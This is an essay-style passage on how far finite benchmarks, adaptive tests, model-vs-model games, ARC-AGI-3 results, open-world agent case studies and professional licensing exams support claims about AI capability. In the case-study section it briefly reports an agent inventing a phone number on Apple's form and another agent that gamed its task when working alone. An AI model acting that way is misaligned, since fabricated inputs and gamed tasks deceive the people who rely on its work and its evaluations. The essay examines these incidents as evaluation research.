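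Srivastava and colleagues claim only that the benchmark protects against memorising exact items. A developer could still train a model on millions of Sudokus generated by the same program. The researchers consider it legitimate for a model to learn a general method from similar problems, since the benchmark is meant to measure such learning. That is reasonable if the claim is about Sudoku, but after such training a high score would be weaker evidence of how well the model solves kinds of puzzle it hasn't practised.

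Their published scores also come from something close to a fixed test set. They used the same random seed, 42, in every experiment so that others could reproduce the results. A program with the same seed and settings produces the same items each time, so testers who want new items have to change the seed.

### Ninety-nine billion tasks in 14 fields

Procedural generation can also produce much longer tasks. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, present DiscoGen, which gives AI agents research problems such as finding a better way to train an image classifier. Seven settings define each task:

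- the field of machine learning
- the parts of the algorithm that the agent may change
- the data sets it can use during development
- the hidden data sets for the final test
- a technical variant, such as the type of network
- the goal, which can be performance, speed or low energy use
- the starting point, either working code or an empty template

For most fields, the number of possible tasks is

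$$N = 2 \cdot 3 \cdot b \cdot (2^m - 1)(3^d - 2^{d+1} + 1)$$

where $m$ is the number of changeable parts, $d$ the number of data sets and $b$ the number of variants. The 2 and the 3 stand for the starting points and goals. The first bracket counts the ways to choose at least one part. Each data set can serve for development, for the final test or for neither, and the second bracket counts the arrangements with at least one data set for each purpose. Predicting greenhouse gas levels, with two parts, four data sets and one variant, gives 6 × 3 × 50, or 900 tasks.

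The 14 fields together contain about 99 billion tasks, but 98% of them belong to a single field, in which several agents learn in a shared environment. That field has 17 data sets, and each additional data set nearly triples the number of tasks. A tester who sampled at random from the whole collection would draw almost entirely from that field, so Goldie and colleagues recommend giving each field its own share of the sample. The 99 billion is a count of combinations and a poor measure of how many different kinds of work the test covers.

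Goldie and colleagues also tested how far practice on generated tasks carries over to new ones. They had a language model revise another agent's instructions 30 times, using the agent's results on generated tasks as feedback. In one version the agent got the same task every time, and in others it got 5, 10 or 30 different tasks. They then tested the agent on new tasks, some from the fields it had practised in and some from fields they had held back. The table gives *Elo ratings*, a chess scale based on head-to-head comparisons.

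| Different tasks used for practice | Rating in practised fields | Rating in held-out fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 978 | 994 |
| 10 | 991 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 1,067 | 1,024 |

Going from one practice task to 30 raised the rating by 102 points in the practised fields and by 41 in the held-out fields. On the usual Elo scale, these leads correspond to winning about 64% and 56% of comparisons. The confidence intervals for the held-out ratings overlap, so the smaller gain could partly be luck. If testers had used only new tasks from the practised fields, they would have overestimated how widely the improvement applied. The held-out fields also belonged to machine learning and had the same task format, so the experiment doesn't measure how much would carry over to a different kind of work.

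### Items that language models write

Language models can write test items that are hard to produce with an ordinary program because they require changing the meaning of a text. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) used several models to write items that test whether a system declines to answer when the text it must rely on is contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. The models started with questions that had clear answers and introduced a flaw, following one of 176 instructions. An item entered the benchmark only if all the models approved it.

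Muhamed and colleagues required unanimous approval because models tended to be lenient with their own items. In one of the two benchmarks, models passed an average of 91.0% of their own items and 82.1% of other models' items. An expert who checked samples of the finished items accepted 93.1% in one benchmark and 88.3% in the other. But the approval process also affects which items get in. Models were good at writing outright contradictions and worse at leaving out a crucial fact or making a question subtly ambiguous. In the benchmark that uses several documents per question, the mix of flaws therefore partly reflects which flaws the models could write well, and it may differ from the mix users encounter.

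Muhamed and colleagues also prove that fresh items keep the measurement error within a chosen margin over repeated rounds of testing. A fixed test loses this guarantee once the quantity of interest has drifted by as much as that margin. With fresh items, covering more rounds requires more items per round. To be 95% confident that the error stays within 3 points in all of twelve rounds, testers would need about 3,430 new items per round, compared with 2,050 for a single round.

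The proof assumes that each sample comes from the population as it is when the test is run. If the 176 instructions stay the same, the generator keeps drawing from the population defined at the start. New items then protect against memorisation, but they don't reflect changes in what people use AI for.

A model could instead propose any task, with no list of instructions. Its proposals might well include tasks that no human author had thought of. But nobody would know the probability of any given proposal, and a different model would probably propose a different mix. Someone would also have to check the answers to tasks for which no solver exists.

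### Choosing items to suit the system

An adaptive test uses existing items but gives each system a different selection, as some school and university entrance exams do for students. The software:

1. starts with an estimate of the system's ability
2. chooses the item that would tell testers most about a system of that ability
3. scores the answer
4. updates the estimate and returns to step 2, until the estimate is precise enough

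Adaptive tests for AI use the logistic model from item response theory to predict answers. In the version without guessing, an item's *Fisher information* measures how much an answer to it would narrow down the system's ability:

$$I = a^2 P(1-P)$$

Here $a$ is the item's discrimination and $P$ is the probability that the system answers correctly. Suppose $a$ is 1.5. If the system's ability equals the item's difficulty, $P$ is 0.5 and the information is 2.25 × 0.25, or 0.56. If its ability is two units higher, $P$ is 0.95 and the information is 0.10, because testers could have predicted the result.

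The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. To reduce it to 0.3, testers would need about 20 well-matched items or 110 of the easy ones.

### How much adaptive tests save

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tried this on six well-known benchmarks. They estimated the difficulty and discrimination of each item from the results of 102 language models, then tested six other models at many stages of training. To check validity, they used a model's estimated rank on one benchmark to predict its rank on another meant to measure the same ability. They also measured how much scores fluctuated between training stages.

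| Method | Rank error, 10 items | Rank error, 500 items | Fluctuation, 10 items | Fluctuation, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain accuracy | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random items, item response theory | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive items, item response theory | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

With 500 items, almost all the improvement in rank prediction came from the scoring method, and adaptive selection mainly made the results steadier. Adaptive selection helped much more when the test was short. On MMLU, the adaptive test gave better predictions and steadier scores than a random sample fifty times as large. It also included fewer mislabelled questions, with an average of 0.01 in a 100-question test, compared with 0.75 in a random sample of the same size.

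Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, used results from more than 3,000 models for a similar system, ATLAS. It stops testing a model once it has given at least 30 items and the standard error of the ability estimate is below a set threshold. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense with 5,600 items in their data, ATLAS needed 41. Its ability estimates differed by an average of 0.157 from estimates based on all the items, on a scale that runs from about −3 for the weakest models to 3 for the strongest. This is good evidence that 41 items can stand in for the full benchmark, but it doesn't show what the full benchmark measures.

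In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) tried adaptive item selection on six safety benchmarks, aiming for a correlation above 0.90 with the ranking from the full benchmark. Where that was attainable, adaptive selection cut the cost by at least 80%, and by 99.9% on one benchmark. Fixed subsets of informative items, the same for every model, cut it by between 80% and 99.8%. Much of the saving therefore comes from leaving out uninformative items, which doesn't require adapting the test to each system.

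### Why an item bank is still a fixed test set

The software needs estimates of an item's difficulty and discrimination before it can choose that item, and those estimates require answers from many systems. An adaptive test therefore depends on an *item bank*, a finite list of items calibrated in advance. Each system gets a different part of the list, but premise 3 applies to the whole list. Testers can add a new kind of task only after enough systems have attempted it, which is a particular drawback for tasks people have only just begun to give to AI.

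The bank also limits how well the test can measure stronger models. Hofmann and colleagues point out that if none of the models used for calibration answered an item correctly, the software can't estimate its difficulty and gives all such items the same maximum value. A new model that is stronger than all the calibration models quickly reaches these items, where the test can no longer distinguish finer levels of difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues recommend recalibrating regularly with newer results.

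Calibration can even narrow the target domain. Li and colleagues removed items that more than 95% of models answered correctly, along with items whose results correlated below 0.1 with the total score. Many weakly correlated items are faulty, but the correlation filter would also remove a question that measured an ability unrelated to the others.

Adaptive selection has a similar effect during the test. A strong system gets few easy items, because its estimated chance of answering them correctly is high. The test therefore misses most of the system's isolated failures on easy questions, which are the failures that surprise users of a system with uneven performance.

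### Items written to defeat a model

People can write test items that a benchmark's designers did not anticipate. In Dynabench, which Douwe Kiela and colleagues introduced in 2021, people tried to write items that current models would get wrong, and new ones when better models arrived. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) describes Dynabench as an early attempt to deal with *saturation*, which occurs when systems score so high that a benchmark is no longer informative.

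Writers who are free to try anything may discover weaknesses nobody was looking for, but the questions they collect are ones that a particular model gets wrong. Suppose models A and B each fail 10% of ordinary questions, and their failures are unrelated. If the writers keep only the questions A gets wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 90%, although the two are equally good. Scores from different rounds aren't comparable either. If the best model scores 70% in one round and 60% in the next, the models may have got worse or the writers may have found harder questions.

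### Games between models

Murphy's own benchmark, Agent Island, is an elimination game between seven language models with anonymous names. In each round, the players talk privately in pairs, argue for their own survival and vote one player out. After five rounds, two players remain, and the eliminated players choose the winner. Because every player responds to what the others say and do, each game produces situations that Murphy could not have written in advance.

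Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models. The probability that model $i$ wins is its skill, $\lambda_i$, divided by the total skill of all the players in the game:

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

GPT-5.5 had the highest estimated skill, 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 with 3.10. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, compared with the 14% expected by chance. Under the formula, its chance of winning is 48% against six opponents with a skill of 1 and 24% against six with a skill of 3.

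A better model can always beat the current leader, so the benchmark is less likely to saturate than a list of questions. But the scores measure skill only relative to the other players, so they would stay the same if every model became equally more persuasive.

A player's score may also depend on which other players are in the pool. Voters from the same developer as a finalist were 8.3 percentage points more likely than other voters to support it. For OpenAI finalists the difference was 15.7 points, so adding more OpenAI models to the pool could raise the scores of those already in it. Murphy acknowledges that this casts doubt on the scoring model, which assumes that a player's skill doesn't depend on its opponents.

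Agent Island goes beyond a list of prepared items, but every situation still arises within one game of alliances and persuasion. A high skill score is evidence that a model can win that game against the other models tested. To use the score as evidence of skill in commercial negotiation, for example, one would need to show that the two are correlated.

### ARC-AGI-3 from March to September 2026

ARC-AGI-3 follows Chollet's proposal to measure how efficiently a system learns, using games meant to be unfamiliar to every system. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the benchmark launched in March with 135 game environments, all of which people had solved without instructions.

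ARC Prize scores each level by dividing a human's number of actions by the system's and squaring the result, with a maximum of 100%. The human is the second-best of ten first-time players. A system that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 scores 1%. An early test showed why unfamiliarity matters. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in one environment with software that people had written for that environment, but 0% in another that the software wasn't made for.

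No model reached 1% at the launch. Scores rose steeply over the next six months, as reports in The Decoder and figures from a newsletter writer, Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, show:

| Date | System | Standard software | With the developer's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| Between March and July | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Between March and July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
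| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

On 28 October, an EconoTimes report on Astra's results (2026) still gave the same two figures. The run with standard software cost about US$26,000, according to ARC Prize.

Squaring makes the rise look more sudden. If a system were equally efficient on every level, a score of 7.8% would mean it took about 3.6 times as many actions as the human. At 30.2% it would take about 1.8 times as many, and at 62.7% about 1.3 times. The same averages could come from a system that plays some levels perfectly and fails the rest.

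The test software caused some of the early failures. Its standard version discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. For *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI kept that reasoning and had the system summarise older material when it ran out of room. Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI called the overall gain a tripling, but 38.3% is nearly five times 7.8%, so it presumably used a different baseline.

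The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's objection. He said that testers may use general settings that are available to every customer and weren't developed for the benchmark, but not software that contains knowledge of the benchmark's format. He conceded that using different settings for different developers makes comparisons less even, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

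### What near-saturation shows about unfamiliar tasks

Astra scored 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning, which means it worked out almost all the games about as efficiently as a good human beginner. ARC Prize used unpublished games, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised them. The September results show that an AI system can learn an unfamiliar game by playing it, at least for games of this kind. In March, someone could have cited ARC-AGI-3 as evidence that AI systems can't do this.

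The result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks in general, because a new game in a known format is only partly unfamiliar. Developers have been able to study the format since the launch, or earlier through a preview in summer 2025. They could train a model on similar puzzles without seeing the hidden ones.

One comparison suggests that this may have happened with Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares its ARC-AGI-3 score with its results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre, but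 the Witness results can't show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributes the ARC-AGI-3 improvement to better reasoning, and both explanations could be partly right. The comparison also doesn't show whether Astra has the same weakness.

All 135 environments count as one family when the claim is about unfamiliar tasks in general, and adding more of them would not show how performance varies between families. The two earlier ARC-AGI editions and Witness add a few more families, all of them puzzles. Nobody can draw unfamiliar tasks at random from a list, because the list would have to include tasks that nobody has thought of yet. A format also becomes more familiar once developers can train on it. Testers could still commission new formats from several independent authors, including some formats that aren't games, and keep each one secret until the test.

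## Case studies of single long tasks

A test that draws new items still produces a success rate, but one verifiable success is enough to show that a system can do a task at all, however testers chose the task. Testers need a sample to show how often the system succeeds. METR's estimates of how long a task AI systems can complete, for example, depend on success rates and so require a sample.

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which a website now collects. In January 2026, Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, solved number 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how people checked the result. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Mathematicians cleared up a misunderstanding about whether a person had supplied one of the ideas. A forum member with a good record of finding earlier solutions looked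 for an earlier solution to this problem and found none.

The argument from open-ended tasks hardly affects this claim. Under premise 4, a score supports claims only about the tasks that the test represents, and this claim is about the task the system did. The premise does apply to the claim that Aristotle "can solve Erdős problems", because that covers problems it hasn't attempted.

### What one success or failure shows

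If a system succeeds at a task with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) uses this formula to distinguish capability (at least one success in $k$ attempts) from accuracy (the success rate on a single attempt). A system with $p$ at 2% has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts, so it can do the task, but it fails too often to be relied on.

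If a system succeeds on its only attempt, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate is at least 5%. If it fails, they can conclude only that the rate is at most 95%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calculates that even 128 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 2.3%.

These figures assume that conditions stay the same, but a system may fail under one set of conditions and succeed under another. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a common type of software vulnerability. When other researchers built better software around the same model, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a success sets a lower limit on what a system can do, but a failure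 can't set an upper limit. They are right that a failure doesn't rule out success under other conditions, but it is still evidence of how the system performs under the conditions tested.

### Open-world evaluations

In May 2026, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* proposed a name and a definition for case studies of long tasks. An *open-world evaluation* typically has five features:

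- it takes place in a real setting, with live users or services
- the task would take a person days or weeks
- there are only one or a few tasks
- people may help with obstacles unrelated to the capability under test
- evaluators rely mainly on reading the agent's logs, which record its actions and reasoning

No single feature decides whether the definition applies. For example, it covers an experiment in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler (a program that turns C code into machine instructions), even though the agents worked in a closed environment.

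Researchers study so few cases partly because of the cost, which was about $20,000 for the compiler alone. They also want early warning of what agents may soon do routinely, so they look for an agent's best performance rather than its average. They allow human help for the same reason. If a CAPTCHA (a puzzle designed to keep bots out) stops an agent, a person can solve it and see whether the agent manages the rest of the task. Giving such help on hundreds of benchmark tasks would be impractical.

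The main criticism of benchmarks in these case studies is that scores mix capability with features of the test environment. A CAPTCHA or a faulty button can make a capable agent fail, so its score is too low. A score can also be too high, because developers can train for any task that is precise enough to grade automatically. Agents may also find the answers online, or write code that passes the tests but that a project's maintainers would reject.

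τ-Bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, seems to both understate and overstate what agents can do. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that the original tests understated agents' capability "by a factor of one-half". Yet some models with high consistency ratings on τ-Bench would probably fail badly with hostile customers.

Open-world evaluations have a version of this problem too, because their results depend on the software around the model, the budget and the people who help. Evaluators can use the logs to work out which of these mattered, but a log may run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so they can easily miss something.

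The researchers surveyed ten experiments from February 2025 to March 2026. Five of them show the range:

| Experiment | What the agents achieved | Where they fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Playing Pokémon | Made progress in the story | Got stuck in one area for about 80 hours |
| Running a small office shop | Made a weekly profit in the second phase | Let people talk them into giving away stock |
| Building a web browser | Displayed simple websites | Stayed far from production quality |
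| Building a C compiler | Compiled the Linux kernel | Broke existing features when fixing bugs, at around 100,000 lines |
| Training a network to work as a computer | Succeeded with human guidance | Gamed the task when working alone |

The achievements in these case studies still show what AI agents can do, but stronger models have come out since and may succeed where the earlier ones failed.

### Publishing an iPhone app

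The researchers also started a project called CRUX to run such evaluations regularly. For the first one, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, software that lets a model work on a computer for days. The researchers were more interested in how it would handle Apple's certificates, forms and review process than in its programming.

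The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times. Four were due to required approvals, Apple's security rules or a software crash. The fifth was avoidable because the agent already had the login details it needed but had lost track of them.

The logs showed behaviour that was not visible from the outcome alone. When Apple's form required a phone number, the agent made one up. Without being told to, it also found a cheaper way to check for Apple's decision and cut its running costs from $35 to $3 an hour. Only $25 of the roughly $1,000 total went on building and submitting the app. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing and its store screenshot had visible formatting errors, so approval was a loose check on quality.

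The experiment shows that an agent can get a simple app into the App Store with this much help, but it gives little idea of how many apps Apple would approve if agents submitted a hundred.

### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a much harder task, based on the main questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. The first question was whether a language model's "personas" can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The second was how to detect when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, becomes less accurate on new data.

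The agents could not look up the answers, and the papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results as conference reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation*. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing credit.

They completed all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People had to remove only one technical obstacle, a bug in OpenClaw.

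The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. In the personas paper, the agent chose the traits by hand and measured them mainly by counting words typical of each. It had also trained the model on text typical of those traits, so the measure may have been circular. The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both reviewers also found the writing hard to follow.

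According to the logs, the agents gave up on ideas too early. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one. Each agent could ask a separate AI reviewer for an opinion. The reviewer never accepted a draft, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so lack of money doesn't explain the rejections.

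Two failures are very weak statistical evidence. Even if the questions had been drawn at random from a larger set, testers could rule out only success rates above about 78% for that set. The logs are more informative because both agents failed in similar ways. GPT-5.6 Sol also failed in similar ways when Kirgis and colleagues gave it the TabPFN question with OpenAI's own agent software. Unlike the other agents, it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, but it also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new.

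Kirgis and colleagues call their results early evidence that leading models "cannot solve weeks-long, open-ended AI research questions", but "did not" would be more accurate than "cannot". The bug forced 14 restarts in one main run and five in the other, though the two runs ended much alike. Pilot runs with reasoning switched off had produced worse papers, so better settings or a newer model might improve the results further.

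The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. One complained, in an aside marked as unsuitable for a formal review, that the agent's paper missed the point of the original. Twelve of the study's co-authors had recorded their predictions beforehand, which makes hindsight bias easier to detect. Their median estimate was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected at least one agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve, which proved too pessimistic.

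### Who chooses and reports the cases

People who run case studies often have a stake in the result. For instance, Anthropic reported on the compiler its own model wrote. Some core members of the CRUX team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They disclose this and say in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they would like "adversarial collaborators" in future studies.

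Failures also tend to go unpublished. The mathematician Terence Tao has warned that this distorts the picture of AI's success on Erdős problems, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. A database of attempts shows an actual success rate of 1–2%. In the same article, Tao notes that a problem may have stayed open for 50 years because nobody seriously tried it. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a systematic screening of 700 problems listed as open. It classed 13 as addressed, but eight of those already had solutions in the literature, leaving five apparently new solutions, or 0.7% of the total.

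Unpublished failures make a success rate look too high, but they don't invalidate a success that can be checked reliably. A computer-verified proof is just as sound if 99 other attempts failed. When the check is unreliable, though, unpublished failures can also cast doubt on whether the system can do the task at all. If reviewers accept 5% of worthless papers, a developer who submits 50 of them has a 92% chance of getting at least one accepted.

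Readers need to know how many papers a developer submitted, because conference reviewing is unreliable enough that one could be accepted by chance. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The number of submissions is known for the system AI Scientist-v2. It wrote three papers that were submitted to a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold.

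Human help is harder to account for. An engineer at Cloudflare used Claude to rebuild most of Next.js, a popular toolkit for making websites, in about a week. But Next.js came with tests that defined what the new version had to do, and existing software already did much of what was needed. Nobody can say how much Claude would have achieved without that help, so any claim about the result has to be about what Claude did with it.

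### What a case report has to record

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* recommends stating the capability under test, documenting human help, publishing logs, monitoring the agent as it works, doing a trial run first and reporting the cost. For readers to judge whether a case supports a claim, the report should include at least:

- the exact claim, and why the evaluators chose this task
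- the model, the software around it, the time allowed and the cost
- each human intervention and the reason for it
- the logs
- who checked the result, and how
- the number of attempts, including pilots and abandoned runs

Pilots can make the final run unrepresentative. Kirgis and colleagues ran their pilots on the same two questions as the final run, then changed the setup. This is reasonable for finding the best an agent can do, but a success rate measured this way could overstate how well the agent would do on questions that hadn't been piloted.

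### From a series of cases to a sample

A series of cases can become a sample if evaluators select the tasks by a fixed rule before any run, keep the conditions the same and publish every result. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) nearly meets these conditions. It used 68 open Erdős problems chosen in advance for their interest and difficulty, allowed $300 per problem and had every solution formally verified. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none.

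Those two solutions show that Astra can solve some open problems of this kind, but they are too few to give a precise success rate. If the 68 problems were a random sample of similar ones, Astra's rate could be from about 0.4% to 10%, and each other model's rate could be as high as 4%. Only Astra solved any of the problems, but the results don't establish that it has a higher success rate than any one of the others.

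Shadow evaluations could also be run on a random sample of a conference's submissions. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the success rate to within 20 percentage points with 95% confidence would take 47 papers, and to within 10 points would take 185. At $3,000 per paper, model use alone would cost about $141,000 for the smaller sample or $555,000 for the larger, and experts would need days to review each paper. Authors would also have to agree to take part, and those who agreed might work on different kinds of questions from those who refused.

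## Professional licensing exams as finite tests of open-ended work

A new doctor will treat thousands of patients whose illnesses and circumstances nobody can list in advance, and a new lawyer will argue over products and laws that don't exist yet. Licensing authorities still use an exam with a limited number of questions to help decide who may practise. AI systems now take the same exams, so defenders of benchmarks can ask why a finite test should be good enough for people but not for machines.

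### How exam makers choose the questions

Exam makers usually start by asking working professionals how often they do each task and how much harm would follow from doing it badly. A committee uses the answers to write a content outline, which gives each subject a share of the exam. If cardiac emergencies get 10% of a 200-question exam, 20 questions must cover them. Because the weights reflect potential harm as well as frequency, a rare emergency can get several questions, more than it would likely get in a test sampled from a usage log.

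The exam makers also need a pass mark. In one common method, a panel of experts estimates how likely a barely competent candidate would be to answer each question correctly. If the estimates for three questions are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, such a candidate should average 2.1 correct answers, which suggests a pass mark of 70%. Exam makers change the questions between sittings and repeat the survey from time to time, because the work changes.

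Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, describe how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) put together the engineering fundamentals exam it gave trainee reactor operators until 2021. The NRC kept a bank of more than 2,100 questions for each of two reactor types, sorted into components, reactor theory and thermodynamics. For each 50-question exam, it took 40 questions from the bank, modified five others and wrote five new ones. Candidates needed 80% to pass, and examiners could not round scores up.

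Fifty questions give only a rough measure of a candidate's ability. If the questions were a random sample from the bank, a candidate able to answer 75% of the bank would have a 26% chance of getting the 40 right answers needed to pass, and one able to answer 85% would have a 12% chance of failing. A longer exam would reduce these errors. But sampling theory only supports inferences from the exam to the bank, because nobody drew the bank at random from everything an operator might face. Inferences from the bank to the work depend on the practice survey, expert judgement and evidence about how licensed people perform later.

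### The modest claim behind a licence

Licensing authorities treat a pass as evidence that a candidate has knowledge and skills that safe practice requires, not as a forecast of how good a doctor or lawyer the candidate will be. This is also the position in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main professional guidelines for American test makers. Kane argued in 1982 that a licensing exam should measure abilities critical to practice instead of predicting performance in general. For example, doctors need to know which drugs are dangerous together to prescribe safely, but that knowledge alone doesn't make them good doctors.

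The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) is a three-part test of medical knowledge and basic patient-centred skills. *Decoupling the United States Medical Licensing Examinations (USMLEs) From the Medical Curriculum* points out that the exam was never meant to predict success in residency, the years of supervised hospital work after medical school. Residency programmes have used the scores to choose between applicants anyway. Users of AI benchmarks make a similar unsupported inference when they treat a passing score as a prediction of later performance.

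### Medical scores and later practice

Even the modest claim needs evidence, since knowledge that made no difference to patients would hardly be essential for safe practice. In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) linked the scores of 1,744 doctors to the records of 150,907 patients with one of five serious conditions, such as pneumonia or stroke, in Pennsylvania hospitals between 2017 and 2019. After adjusting for the patients' age and other illnesses, and for some characteristics of doctors and hospitals, they found that each standard deviation increase in a doctor's score was associated with 6% lower odds of dying in hospital (95% interval 1% to 11%).

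About 2.7% of the patients died. At that rate, the result amounts to roughly 1.6 fewer deaths per thousand patients, with a range from 0.3 to 2.9. That difference would matter a great deal across a health system, but it is far too small to show which of two doctors will do better with a particular patient.

The study also shows only an association between doctors' exam scores and patient deaths. Doctors with higher scores may work in hospitals with more nurses or better equipment, and Abulela and colleagues had no data on either. Hospitals accounted for 12% of the variation in the risk of death and doctors for 5%. Patients whose doctors had graduated from medical schools abroad had 17% lower odds of dying than patients of US graduates with the same score, so the score doesn't reflect some difference between the doctors or between their patients. The researchers did the study within the National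 Board of Medical Examiners, which controls access to USMLE data and has an interest in showing that the exam works.

Norcini and colleagues had found almost the same effect in 2024 using the same hospital records, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance at MRCGP and MRCP(UK) assessments* adds a different kind of evidence. It finds that poor results in two sets of postgraduate exams predict later disciplinary action against British doctors.

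Evidence from supervisors' ratings is weaker. *Decoupling* cites a systematic review that found minimal correlation between two parts of the USMLE and measures such as internship supervisors' ratings, although another study found a slight association among emergency medicine residents. *USMLE Scores Predict Success in ABEM Initial Certification* (Harmouche, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) compared 197 residents' scores with their success in a later certification exam. One exam can predict another because both depend on the same knowledge and test-taking skill, so this is weak evidence about patient care. All of these studies concern doctors, so they cannot show whether bar exam results predict how well lawyers serve their clients.

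### The candidates who fail

Researchers can't observe how people who never pass would have treated patients, which probably makes the exam look less predictive than it is. Suppose scores and quality of practice correlate at 0.5 among all candidates, and the top 70% pass. If both follow a normal distribution, the correlation among those who pass is only about 0.38, because the lowest scorers are missing. For the same reason, a study of licensed doctors can show that higher scores go with fewer deaths, but not how much more harm one pass mark would prevent than another.

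Researchers don't have this problem with AI. They can run a system that failed a medical exam on old patient records without endangering anybody, so they can check directly whether systems that fail do worse at the work than systems that pass.

### What the exam takes for granted

A licensing exam comes after several other checks. Medical students train for years before they qualify, and residents treat patients under supervision. Reactor operators also had to pass a written exam about their own plant and an operating test. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) describes the requirements for joining Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates need a law degree, a pass in an earlier professional exam, at least five years' experience and a clean criminal record before they take the chamber's exam.

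Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"*, argue that passing a licensing exam doesn't imply the same expertise in an AI system as in a person, because people take these exams at a point in their education that implies a certain level of training. An example with invented percentages shows how the same result can be strong evidence about people and weak evidence about AI systems. Suppose 90% of medical graduates are ready to practise, and the exam passes 95% of those who are ready and 30% of those who aren't. A graduate who passes is then 97% likely to be ready. Now suppose 10% of AI systems are ready, and the exam still passes 95% of those, but also passes 90% of the unready ones because their developers trained them on similar questions. A system that passes then has about a 10% chance of being ready.

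Examiners also rely on abilities that nearly all candidates share. They don't need to check whether a doctor will notice that a patient is confused, or will remember at the end of a consultation what the patient said at the start. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but an AI system may fail at a task that looks much like one it can do. An exam for AI would therefore have to test abilities that nobody would think to test in a person.

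Courts and professional boards provide a further check after the exam. A doctor who harms patients can lose her licence, which gives her a reason to refer a case she doesn't understand to a specialist. An AI system has no licence or income to lose, though its developer or the hospital that uses it may be liable and can withdraw it. A hospital could supervise a system's work for a period, much like a residency, but would have to consider repeating this when the developer released a new version. A fault in a widely used model can also affect more patients than one doctor's misunderstanding, because it can affect patients in every hospital that uses the model.

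### AI systems as exam candidates

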